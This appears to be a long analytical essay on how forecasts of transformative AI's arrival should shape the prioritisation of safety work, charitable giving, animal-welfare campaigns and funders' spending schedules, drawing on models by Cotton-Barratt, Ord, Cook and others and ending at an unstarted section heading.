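The result changes if the danger is temporary. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) considers a risk of 20% per century that later falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 16 centuries of human existence if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only 2.8 if it lasts ten. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon, but he leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage such risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that even a constant risk might be much lower than 0.1% a year, which would make the future far more valuable.

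Continuing risk lowers the value of preventing a takeover on every timeline, so it affects the comparison between early and late AI only if the date changes how safe the world is afterwards. If a well-prepared transition in 2035 left a risk of 1% per century and a hurried one in 2027 left 2%, the later future would be worth 99 centuries and the earlier one 49. That twofold difference is larger than either of Forethought's thresholds for 2027. The earlier future could also be the safer one, since a government that won absolute control in a fast takeoff might be very good at preventing later catastrophes, even if it was very bad to live under.

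## What becomes of work that grows or pays off late?

The value of a lecture that persuades a student to become a safety researcher depends on what she does over the next decade, and so on whether she has that long before advanced AI arrives. The same is true of founding a research field, building a movement or rising through the ranks of a ministry. Short timelines make such work less valuable, which is the main consideration against the argument from neglectedness.

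### Course setting, self-improvement and growth

In his 2014 essay, Ord described three kinds of work that are worth more the earlier people do them. The first is course setting, which means noticing that a movement is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. If people are training specialists in one danger when they should be building more flexible skills, they waste more effort every year that nobody notices. Ord counted his own essay as an example of course setting.

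Self-improvement is a lasting gain in ability that takes little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. Someone who makes such a gain early has more years to use it. Organisations can improve themselves too, and Ord thought lowering their risk of collapse was particularly important.

Growth is work that produces more work later. Ord's main example was movement building, in which some new members go on to recruit others. He thought an extra hour spent on this early could very well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that a movement growing too fast might lose its core values or fall apart.

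A hundredfold return on recruiting would take decades if an hour of it grew at the same rate as effective altruism, which Forethought puts at 10–25% a year. At 25%, an hour spent at the start of 2026 becomes about 1.6 hours by the end of 2027, 9 by the end of 2035 and 87 by the end of 2045. At 10%, it becomes 1.2, 2.6 and 6.7. Ord's guess was reasonable for the risk he was writing about, which was 25 to 35 years away, but people planning for 2027 can't expect a return close to that.

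### A seed in a growing field

In Cotton-Barratt's first model, work done today has no effect on how much other people do. His second model takes the opposite extreme, where if somebody raises the total work done so far on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher than it would have been until the deadline.

Let h be the work done on a problem so far, and let the total grow at a rate g. After T years the total is h × e^(gT). One extra unit of work today is a seed that grows at the same rate, so by the deadline it has become e^(gT) units. Under the 1/x rule, each of those units is worth a constant, c, divided by the total. The value of the seed is therefore

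e^(gT) × c / (h × e^(gT)) = c / h

and T has dropped out. A later deadline gives the seed more time to grow, but the field around it grows just as fast, and each unit of the harvest loses value in the same proportion. In the earlier example of a problem that would take between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, 1% more work adds about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success, whether the total at the deadline is 1,000 researcher-years or 100,000.

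With the date gone, Cotton-Barratt was left with two ratios:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The second compares how much work the later and earlier problems had already received. His five estimates were 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. With the two highest estimates, work on early AI is instead 1.4 and 2.2 times as valuable as work on later AI. So the model removes early AI's advantage from having less work ahead of it, but not its advantage from past neglect.

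Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Comparing them also shows when growth is better than direct work on the same problem. A seed is worth c/h and a fully relevant unit of direct work is worth c/r, where r is the total by the deadline. The seed is therefore worth r/h times as much, which is the factor by which the total will multiply before the deadline. A seed is worth two units of direct work if the total will only double by an early deadline, and thirty if it will grow thirtyfold by a late one. Cotton-Barratt therefore concluded that work on later AI is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts, and that people should design it with that in mind.

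### Ceilings and slow starts

Ord called the second model's assumptions, including that growth never levels off, probably unrealistic. He expected a movement to grow quickly only until the people easiest to reach or most naturally interested had joined. After that, he suggested, an early push is more like self-improvement, which gives a one-time gain, than like compound interest.

A ceiling on how much work people do each year restores some of the advantage of earlier AI arrival dates. Suppose total work grows at a steady 25% a year until it reaches 400 units at the end of 2035, and then grows by 100 units a year. A recruitment drive today brings the whole process forward by a tenth of a year. Until the end of 2035, the drive makes the total about 2.5% higher. After that, the gain stays fixed at about 10 units, because the drive only made the field reach its ceiling slightly sooner. By the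 end of 2045, those 10 units are only 0.7% of the 1,400-unit total. Under logarithmic returns, the drive is therefore worth about 3.5 times as much if AI arrives at the end of 2035 as if it arrives ten years later.

The model also assumes that past work drives growth. If most newcomers join because of a frightening accident or a popular product, they would have joined without the recruitment drive, and the seed barely grows. The first model then applies, in which early work was more valuable.

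Slow starts have the opposite effect. The seed in the model begins to grow on the first day, but a student may need four years of training before she does any useful work or inspires anyone else to, in which case she would add nothing by the end of 2027. The claim that the date cancels out is therefore more believable when the choice is between later dates, such as 2035 and 2040.

Concrete research results are useful for an early deadline and may still attract people if the deadline turns out to be late. Ord noted that a movement is hard to keep together if its subject stays abstract for too long, so a few such results can help with recruiting and fundraising.

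### How much does a late arrival cost?

In 2026 Ord gave a longer list of slow projects: founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, finishing a doctorate, changing career, rising through a large institution and training promising students. He wrote that faster options will beat most of these over three years, but that some of them become very valuable over longer periods.

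He gives the example of writing another book, which he used to think there wasn't time for. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for readers to act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if he ignored AI timelines.

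By the same calculation, the book would keep less of its value on shorter timelines. Greenblatt estimates a 50% chance within five years, which would leave the book with half its value, though his estimate is for full automation of AI research. The 80% figure also assumes that the book does all its good at the five-year mark. A book that persuades people for twenty years would lose some of its value if AI arrived in year seven.

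Whether to write the book depends on what else the author could do. Suppose the alternative is research that does one unit of good whenever AI arrives. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI comes early and the book does no good in that case, the book must do 1.25 units of good in the other cases to match the research. If the research would do three times as much good when AI comes early, its expected value rises to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units, and the book must do 1.75. With a 50% chance that AI comes early, the book must do 2 units in the first scenario and 4 in the second.

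Ord acknowledged that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He still guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain best about half the time after accounting for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next best. The thresholds of 1.25 and 1.75 make this guess look reasonable for a five-year project on his own timelines. Far fewer projects would meet a threshold of 4.

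Toby Ord's own career includes two encouraging examples. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When he started writing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, he worried that AI might arrive too soon for the book to matter, but he has since met many people who work on these risks because they read it. Both examples were chosen in hindsight and began when AI was further off, so they are weak evidence of how an average organisation founded in 2026 will do.

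### Benefits that come year by year

Short timelines also affect causes that have nothing to do with AI. A vaccine or a better-designed barn does good every year, but transformative AI might end that benefit early by killing everyone or by making the improvement unnecessary. In 2022 Tristan Cook argued in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* that funders who focus on the near term should therefore move some money from slow interventions to fast ones.

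The size of the effect is easy to estimate if the chance of disruption is the same every year. If the median date of disruption is m years away, a benefit that would otherwise last N years from today lasts on average

(m / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−N/m))

years. The table applies this to three made-up projects.

| Benefit without disruption | Expected years, ten-year median | Expected years, four-year median |
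|---|---|---|
| 2 years, starting now | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 30 years, starting now | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| 25 years, starting in 5 years | 8.4 | 2.4 |

Shortening the median timeline from ten years to four reduces the quick benefit by about 10%, the thirty-year benefit by more than half, and the late-starting benefit by about 70%.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that launched a fund in May 2026 to spread donations across causes, uses a simpler rule for catastrophe. Under a worldview in which a near-term AI catastrophe has a 30% probability, the organisation's model cuts the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI risk by 30%. This undervalues a project that will do all its good before the catastrophe and overvalues one that needs decades. The model also has separate weights for benefits in different periods, from the first five years to beyond 500 years, and users can correct for the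 problem by setting these weights with AI in mind.

### Lives, incomes and bednets

In 2022, GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities in global health, discounted future benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points to allow for major changes in the world. Delaney argued in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* that this was too low, because Ajeya Cotra had just put a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2040, which implies a discount of about 3.8% a year for AI alone. Raising the total rate to 7% would cut the estimated value of charities that treat children for intestinal worms by 45–46%, because much of that value comes from higher earnings in adulthood. With a median forecast of ten years from today, the discount for AI alone would be 6.7% a year.

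Readers raised two objections, and Delaney granted both. Transformative AI might take years to reach the poorest countries, so its arrival wouldn't immediately end the benefits there. And if AI goes well, saving a life now may be worth more, because the person may live longer or better.

Suppose a donation saves a child who would otherwise have had 60 more years to live, and AI arrives in ten years with a 20% chance of killing everyone. The donation adds 10 years of life if the donor counts only the years before AI, and an expected 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50 years if she counts the later years too. If safe AI gives the child 90 further years instead of 50, the expected total is 82, more than the 60 without AI. A project that raises the same child's income from the age of twenty may add little, because safe AI may have made the child rich by then anyway. So short timelines weaken the case for slow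 income gains much more than the case for saving lives soon.

Short timelines can also be a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would give GiveWell's recommended programmes $1 billion that year instead of the planned $175 million. It expects that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world far richer and reduce the need for such giving later.

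A commentary on the EA Forum, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, concluded that AI wealth and short timelines are now "setting budgets for bednets". That gives timelines too much of the credit. Coefficient Giving called AI progress a secondary factor. Its main reason was that it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from its principal donors and from others, and wants charities to be big enough to use it. (The announcement said only that this money depends on "extremely volatile assets", which the commentary takes to mean shares in AI companies.)

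### Which animals would benefit in time?

The most detailed attempt to sort projects by speed comes from animal welfare. Hazo's *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* (2025) examines how soon each kind of work improves animals' lives. A machine that stuns shrimp or fish before slaughter starts to help as soon as somebody installs it. Campaigns against eating beef may help no cattle for 18 to 22 months, because the cattle due for slaughter in that time already exist. Moving hens out of cages can take months or years of building work, and switching to slower-growing chickens requires several generations of breeding stock. Hazo thought that cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, would probably come too late, and that training young advocates also looked less attractive.

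A reader who works on corporate campaigns replied that some of this was already out of date. Breeders had begun to build up slower-growing flocks, so expanding them would take more like a year or two. The reader added that breed affects a chicken's welfare much more than slaughter method does. The table gives an idea of how much larger a benefit must be to make up for a delay. A benefit that starts in five years, and ends at the same time as one that starts now, must be about 1.5 times as large per year to match it on a ten-year median, and 2.4 times as large on a four-year median.

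Short timelines can also make delaying tactics look better. Suppose a new farm would take five years to build, and campaigners can either delay it by five years or stop it altogether. If AI makes farming obsolete in ten years, both achieve the same thing, since the farm never operates. If farming lasts twenty years, delaying the farm prevents five years of operation and stopping it prevents fifteen. As one of Hazo's readers pointed out, delay prevents the same five years in both cases. It looks better on the short timeline only because stopping the farm prevents fewer years of operation.

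All these comparisons ignore what happens after AI transforms the world. The review that prompted Hazo's post recommended doing so unless there is a specific reason to expect an effect to last. For example, a restaurant chain's promise to buy cage-free eggs may mean nothing once the chain, or the egg industry, no longer exists. In the review, a rough allowance for AI cut an estimate of how long the pledges won by one charity in Poland would stay relevant from a median of 37 years to nine. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* accepts that focusing on quick results is a plausible response, but notes that this would require advocates to change their approach, because many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. It suggests planning for the world after AI as an alternative that is less likely to succeed but has a much larger possible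 payoff.

Some work could become more valuable because AI comes soon. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, gives the example of cultivated meat, the field in which he makes grants. If AI solves the scientific problems quickly, regulation will hold the product back, so lobbying for permission to sell it is more valuable on short timelines than on long ones. He suspects that most fields have neglected projects of this kind that would do 10 to 100 times as much good as an ordinary grant if AI arrives soon. At ten times, a 25% chance of early AI would make such a project worth 2.5 ordinary grants even if it achieved nothing otherwise. The multiples are guesses, though, and at three times the project would be worth only 0.75 of an ordinary grant on the same assumptions.

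Hazo and Conrad reach nearly opposite conclusions about cultivated meat because they disagree about what happens just before the transformation. Hazo doubted that AI could change the economics of meat substitutes without transforming everything else soon afterwards, which would leave little time for the new products to replace farmed animals. Conrad's conclusion depends on a period in which AI speeds up science while shops, regulators and people who eat chicken carry on much as before. If that period lasts five years, permission to sell cultivated meat could spare a great many animals. If it lasts six months, it may end before breeders have cut back their flocks, in which case farmers will have raised nearly as many chickens as before.

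## Should early scenarios come first because later ones can wait?

If companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, people who want to influence how that goes must act very soon. People preparing for automation in 2045 have more time, and others will join them. So it seems the field should work on early scenarios now and turn to later ones if 2027 ends without full automation.

This sequencing argument is about which hours of work are still available for each scenario, while the neglectedness argument is about how much an hour is worth in each. A planner who thinks both scenarios deserve the same total effort might still give all of this year's effort to the early one, because next year's can go to the later one.

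Delaney argues that preparing for an early date has option value, because people can change their plans if the date passes. If they prepare for a late date instead, they may discover their mistake when there is no time left to correct it. The 2023 list on the EA Forum compares this to a student who has the wrong deadline in mind, since finishing too early usually does much less harm than missing the deadline. Cotton-Barratt also argued for putting early scenarios first because people may never face the later ones. Another catastrophe could come first, or unforeseen events could ruin long preparations.

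### Five hundred people and two dates

The 2023 list illustrates the argument with a toy case. A planner directs 500 people, the only ones who will ever work on AI safety. Transformative AI will arrive in either 2033 or 2043, with a 50% chance of each, and the planner wants to divide the total effort in proportion to those probabilities. If AI doesn't arrive in 2033, all 500 people will spend the next decade on the 2043 scenario, which comes to 5,000 person-years. The 2033 scenario gets an equal share only if everyone works on it for the whole first decade. Splitting the first decade evenly would leave 2,500 person-years for 2033 and 7,500 for 2043.

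The list's author expected the field to grow, which makes an equal division impossible. If 1,500 people worked in the second decade, the late scenario would receive 15,000 person-years even if nobody had worked on it before 2033, three times the most the early scenario could receive. A shorter second period would have the opposite effect. If the two dates were 2033 and 2035, the second period would supply only 1,000 person-years, and an equal division of the 6,000 total would put 60% of the first decade's work on the early scenario.

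Dividing effort in proportion to probability is best if the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, as it does under the 1/x rule. We can generalise the toy case under the same assumption. Let p be the probability of early arrival. The first period supplies one unit of labour, and the second supplies k units, all of which go to the late scenario. A unit of first-period work on the late scenario counts as g units by the time people need it, where g is above 1 if the work grows in the meantime and below 1 if much of it turns out to be irrelevant.

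Suppose also that the two scenarios are equally important, that their difficulty is equally uncertain, and that work on one does nothing for the other. If the planner gives the early scenario a share s of the first period's labour, she wants to maximise

p × ln(s) + (1 − p) × ln(g × (1 − s) + k)

and the best share is

s = p × (1 + k/g)

or 100% if the formula gives more than that.

| Probability of early arrival (p) | Later labour (k) | Growth of early work on the late scenario (g) | Best early share |
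|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | 80% |
| 20% | 3 | 3 | 40% |
| 20% | 3 | 10 | 26% |

The first row is the original toy case. In the other rows, early arrival is only 20% likely, but the best early share is always above 20%. The share never falls below p here, however large g becomes, because the second period's labour can only go to the late scenario. It could fall below p if early work were nearly hopeless, as on the flat part of a success curve, because the planner would then have to give the early scenario less weight.

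The choice of early share makes only a small difference. In the earlier example of a problem that needs between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with k = 3 and g = 1, raising the early share from 20% to the best value of 80% increases the overall chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points. If g is really 3, choosing 80% instead of 40% lowers that chance by about one percentage point.

### Which work can wait?

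People with similar forecasts can reach very different conclusions because they disagree about g. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that companies will fully automate AI research within two and a half years. If people will later do three times as much work, and nothing is lost by waiting (g = 1), everyone should work on the early scenario until then. If early work on the late scenario would triple in value (g = 3), only half of them should. Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, which lowers those shares to 80% and 40%. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts use different thresholds and periods, but changing g affects the shares much more than switching forecasts does.

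No single value of g fits all work on late scenarios. Ord guessed in 2014 that specific research done decades ahead is worth less than a tenth as much as later research. That implies a g below 0.1, so such work can wait. He also guessed that an hour of early movement building might produce a hundred hours later, which implies a g of about 100, at least while growth lasts. Forethought doubts that all long-timeline work can be postponed without loss, and Delaney says that community building can't be rushed at the end.

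Only some work on later scenarios can wait. A detailed proposal for regulating the AI companies of 2040 would probably be better if written in 2038. But an institution that needs ten years to become influential has to start by 2030 to be ready by 2040. Waiting may rule out projects whose steps must be done in sequence, because extra staff later can't replace the lost years. A field that wants to concentrate on early scenarios should therefore postpone the tasks that can wait and keep some people on those that can't.

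The toy case also makes postponement look safer than it is, because it has only two possible dates. If 2033 passes without AI, everyone knows that it will come in 2043 and starts preparing. But Ord thinks the actual uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, when only blunt, hurried responses will be left.

Suppose transformative AI, if it has not yet arrived, always has a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years. Every five years, a planner faces the same choice between an early scenario that needs attention now and a later one that can apparently wait. If she always gives everything to the next five years, she will never start a project that takes ten. Yet there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that AI will not arrive within ten years, which would give her time to finish one.

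### Does work for 2027 still help in 2035?

Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones in most areas, and thinks work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. If he is right, a field that concentrates on scenarios for 2027 is also doing much of the work it would need for 2035.

The 2023 list tentatively makes the same claim and gives examples. Research on supervising AI systems and understanding how they work internally seems useful whether timelines are short or long, as do American regulation and better governance within the leading companies. Long career plans made for long timelines are of little use if timelines turn out to be short. Someone who moves abroad to gain citizenship in a country that matters more for AI may have achieved nothing relevant by 2027.

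Both halves of Greenblatt's claim matter. In the case above, where p is 20% and both k and g are 1, the best early share is 40%. If each unit of early work also counts as half a unit in the late scenario, and late work does nothing for the early one, that share doubles to 80%. But if half of the late work carries over to the early scenario as well, the best early share falls to zero. With these numbers, late work protects against early arrival well enough that the planner gains more by adding to it than by aiming work at the early scenario.

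In many cases, work done for short timelines transfers badly to longer ones. Suppose a company would need about 18 months to get today's best safety idea into its products. If AI is two years away, the company should assign engineers to this now. If AI is fifteen years away, a better idea will probably come along and most of the engineers' work will be wasted, although they may learn how to do it faster next time. Safety research that assumes today's way of training AI could also lose much of its value if developers find a different one. This happened to many computer vision and language processing techniques when deep learning replaced them.

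Some work that helps on a short timeline does harm on a long one. The American limits on chip exports to China may preserve an American lead if AI comes soon, but Ord thinks they could have backfired by 2035. He says the White House considered this danger while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. In the calculation above, if each unit of early work undid half a unit of late work, the best share for early work would fall from 40% to about 27%.

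A project can also look pointless on a short timeline but vital on a longer one. Ord suggests that trying to build a European alternative to the leading American AI projects is pointless if AI is two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away. Work done for the two-year case would not substitute for it. Greenblatt's claim is most convincing for technical research on systems like today's and least convincing for geopolitics.

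### If the date passes

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt warned that if work on early scenarios became too large and conveyed confidence that AI was coming soon, it could look silly if the threat didn't arrive when expected. It might then be harder to draw attention to the more likely late scenario. He thought people could guard against this.

The reaction to *AI 2027* will soon test whether work on later scenarios can wait. Ord expects some people to treat the scenario as discredited once 2027 has passed, because so many media outlets reported an illustrative story as a precise prediction. He observes that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

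Readers of his essay argued over whether the scenario should have used a later year. One of the scenario's co-authors explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He later moved it to 2028, but changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. A critic thought people in the public eye should be more conservative, since the public would dismiss the authors as "tech-bro idiots" if nothing happened. Someone else replied that it may be just as prudent to warn people about a serious danger that could come sooner than they expect, even if it is less than 50% likely.

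Lost credibility could easily matter more than getting the division of labour right. In the case where p is 20%, k is 3 and g is 1, moving from a 20% early share to an 80% share raised the overall chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points. If a failed prediction drove people away and halved the work done in the second period, that chance would fall by about 5.5 points. A slightly more than one in four chance of this happening would therefore cancel the gain. The halving is an invented figure, and a frightening AI system might bring people back whatever anyone had predicted.

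These losses come mostly from what people say in public. A research team can work only on the 2027 scenario while telling journalists that AI will probably come later. When a reader asked Ord how to explain this to the public, he suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. A fundraiser or campaigner may find that harder, because urgency often persuades people to help.

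Another drawback of putting early scenarios first is that it can encourage compromises, which Ord advised against. Safety advocates might reasonably give up some principles to please officials and companies that were about to make the decisive choices. But if AI arrives in 2035, those officials and companies may no longer have any influence, and their successors may remember which side the advocates took.

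### Hedging and betting

Ord accepts much of the case for early work. He recommends hedging against early arrival by giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for them. This differs from betting on early arrival, which means acting as though it were going to happen.

He compares the situation to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. One year is too short to build defences that would divert the lava, so the mayor needs an evacuation plan. But if she does nothing else and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, she will have wasted the time the town had to build the defences.

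Even the forecast of Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, is a reason to prepare for both early and later scenarios. Ord reads it as giving a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who accepted this forecast but planned only for the current term would be ignoring 72% of the probability.

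Whether a field is hedging or betting depends on more than the share of effort it gives to early scenarios. Giving them 80% can be a reasonable hedge even when early arrival is only 20% likely, provided that later work loses nothing by waiting. It starts to look like a bet when the remaining 20% leaves nobody to begin the slow projects.

Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. He believes the people already working to make AI go well are hedging strongly, and that there is a risk they have gone further and are betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything they are working on, but he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. Public pleas are a poor measure of how people spend their time. Delaney has suggested a better one, which is to analyse how much of the safety community's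 effort goes to each timeline.

### Is the community preparing for early AI in the right way?

Even if most people in the field have early AI in mind, their work may not help much if AI does come early. Dickens made this argument about a large part of the field in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025) and repeated it in a comment under Ord's essay. He agreed that people should hold broad timelines but denied that the community was hedging well. In his view, it does too much alignment research and too little to slow AI down. The less time there is, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment, and the more valuable extra time becomes.

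Dickens's essay is about the problems that would remain even if alignment were solved, such as misuse, the welfare of AI systems and the gradual loss of human control over society. He doesn't expect research to solve them if transformative AI arrives within a decade. Philosophers have made very little progress on some comparable problems in 300 years, and nobody can tell how close the new ones are to a solution. There are also several new problems, and failing to solve just one could be catastrophic.

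One alternative is to develop human-level AI first and use it to solve the remaining problems before anyone builds superintelligence. Dickens thinks AI will probably get good at AI research before it gets good at philosophy, because nobody knows how to judge philosophical work well enough to train a system on it. Unless people stopped development then, superintelligence would arrive before the remaining problems were solved. He concludes that under this plan, the best thing to do now is to lay the groundwork for a pause.

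Dickens favours a pause overall, though with doubts. Companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore other problems, such as the welfare of AI systems, which makes the case for a pause stronger for those problems than for alignment. The case is weakened, however, because most people don't care much about AI welfare either, so an aligned superintelligence might handle such questions better than people would with more time. He also doubts that a global pause is achievable.

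Two of his readers objected. One saw no reason why human-level AI couldn't solve problems that people could. The other was researching inequality and the concentration of power, and wanted a global pause. This reader knew of some steps that might reduce inequality, but had no idea how to help bring about a pause. If many researchers are in the same position, moving them to work on a pause would achieve less than the comparison of the two causes suggests.

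Ord and Dickens could both be right. The community could be putting most of its effort into early scenarios, as Ord suspects, but choosing projects that won't succeed in them, as Dickens argues. Telling researchers to focus on short timelines wouldn't fix this if they did the same alignment research with an earlier deadline. Slowing AI, unlike most responses to early AI, can change which scenario people face. A successful delay would give slow projects more time to finish, so people working on those projects also have a reason to support it.

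### Regret and impact

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026), Ord tells Rob Wiblin that a common mistake about timelines is choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact. Someone who spends four years building an institution, only for AI to arrive and make it useless, would feel like a "chump". Ord points out that this feeling doesn't show the decision was wrong given what the person knew at the time.

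Trying to avoid regret can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a quick project does one unit of good whenever AI comes, while a slow one does 1.5 units if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. Choosing the slow project loses a whole unit if AI comes early, while choosing the quick one loses only half a unit if AI comes late. Someone who wants to minimize her worst regret will therefore choose the quick project. But with a 20% chance of early arrival, the slow project has the higher expected value, at 1.2 units against 1.

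Ord suggests that the risk of AI coming first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even by half. That hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. But few people have a project like that available, and people easily overestimate the value of a project they already want to do.

Fear of regret can also push people away from short timelines, as Cotton-Barratt worried when few people expected AI soon. He recognised that people's liking for close, concrete problems could bias them the other way, but he guessed that the fear of looking silly was stronger. Among people who now expect AI within a few years, it would be embarrassing to be halfway through a doctorate when it arrives.

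Ord's remedy is for people to specialise. Governments and the safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible period, but no individual has to prepare for all of them. If the best early share is 40%, a field of 1,000 people can have 400 who work only on early scenarios and 600 who work only on later ones. Cotton-Barratt likewise preferred a portfolio of separate efforts to a search for one strategy that handles both cases well. A team preparing for early AI can then make firm assumptions about what kind of system will arrive and solve the problem for that kind alone, while other people look for a more general solution.

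## Is the answer the same for money as for labour?

A donor can save this year's money and give it later, but a researcher can't save this year's working time. The money will probably also grow if invested. At 8.5% a year, roughly the historical return on large American companies' shares, $1 million at the end of 2026 becomes about $2.1 million by the end of 2035. Donors therefore have some choice about which timeline to spend their money on. But the money is useful only once people with the right skills put it to work, and on a short timeline there may not be enough of them.

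Whether to save money depends partly on the chance that AI arrives before it is spent. Suppose money becomes useless once AI arrives, a dollar otherwise buys as much next year as it does now, and the risk is the same every year. Ord's forecast of a 20% chance within five years implies a risk of about 4.4% a year. A dollar saved for a year at 8.5% then has an expected value of 1.085 × 0.956, or about $1.04. Greenblatt's forecast of 50% within about five years implies about 13% a year, which reduces the expected value to about 94 cents. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile under Ord's forecast but not under Greenblatt's, although the two use different thresholds for AI's arrival. The answer could change if money buys much less next year, or if it is still useful after companies automate AI research.

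### Workers and funders

Forethought gives workers and funders different advice on preventing an AI takeover. It thinks knowledgeable people who can start at once plausibly have the most leverage on the 2027 timeline, while funders should focus on dates closer to 2035.

On a short timeline, talent will probably be scarcer than money. Forethought doubts that funders could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars with so little time to launch projects and train people. If a fund already has more money than it can spend well before the end of 2027, an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to it on that timeline, but an extra researcher who needs no training could be worth a great deal. By 2035 the same fund would have had time to build up its grantees gradually. But Forethought thinks good uses for money may be hard to find again by 2045, because the field may be too crowded or too much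 of the important work may have moved to China.

Funders might also one day be able to buy labour directly, by paying for AI researchers instead of human ones. A slower takeoff would leave more time to do this, which is Forethought's other reason for steering funders towards later timelines. Funders could do this only if developers sell outsiders access to their best systems instead of keeping them for their own research, and if competition for computing power doesn't make access too expensive. In a forum comment, Cook guessed that saved capital most likely won't be useful, which is a reason to give more aggressively now.

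### A spending schedule from 2022

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model this choice with a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk, which they put at $4 billion. Each year the funder divides the money between research, influence and saving. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is how much control people have over how companies develop AI, through personal contacts or laws.

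With Cook's best guesses filled in, the stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change each year at these rates:

M′ = r × M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Here x_R and x_I are the yearly spending on research and on influence, and r is the growth rate of unspent money, which falls from 20% to 8.5%. c is the amount of influence a dollar buys.

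Because the exponents on spending are small, returns diminish sharply within any one year. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Ignoring growth and decay, a funder who spends one unit of money a year for ten years adds ten units of research. If she has to spend the same ten units in two years, she adds only 2 × 5^0.3, or about 3.2. These diminishing returns represent a shortage of people and projects in the model.

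Research goes out of date at 3% a year, while influence halves in about 2.8 years, partly because the companies that people can influence may fall behind. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

Research and influence together determine how prepared people are, and an S-shaped success curve turns preparedness into a chance of success, Q. The funder looks for the spending schedule that maximises

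U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is her timeline and d is the yearly risk, set at 2%, that something else makes the work irrelevant, such as another catastrophe. The table gives the average share of capital that she should spend each year between 2022 and 2030, for three levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AI had come in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
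|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 35% | 8% | 5% |

(The essay isn't consistent about the hard cases. Other passages give 6% for 2040, and 6.5% or 9% for 2050.)

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% of their capital on AI risk each year. Open Philanthropy, for example, spent $80 million on it in 2021, a little under 3% of the money it intended for AI if that was a sixth of its $17.8 billion.

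Because of the shape of the success curve, greater difficulty means the funder should spend faster if AI will probably arrive early and more slowly if it will probably arrive late. When safety is hard and AI will probably arrive by 2030, she has to spend quickly to have any chance of reaching the steep part of the curve. If AI will probably come around 2050 instead, she does better to let her money grow and reach the steep part later. With ten times as much money, she should spend a much larger share of it each year, because the steep part is already within reach.

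Spending at the wrong time does the most harm when AI is close. The best schedule scores about 39% higher on U than spending a constant 4% a year for medium difficulty and a median AI arrival date of 2030, but less than 2% higher for the hard case and a median of 2050.

### Betting against one's own forecast

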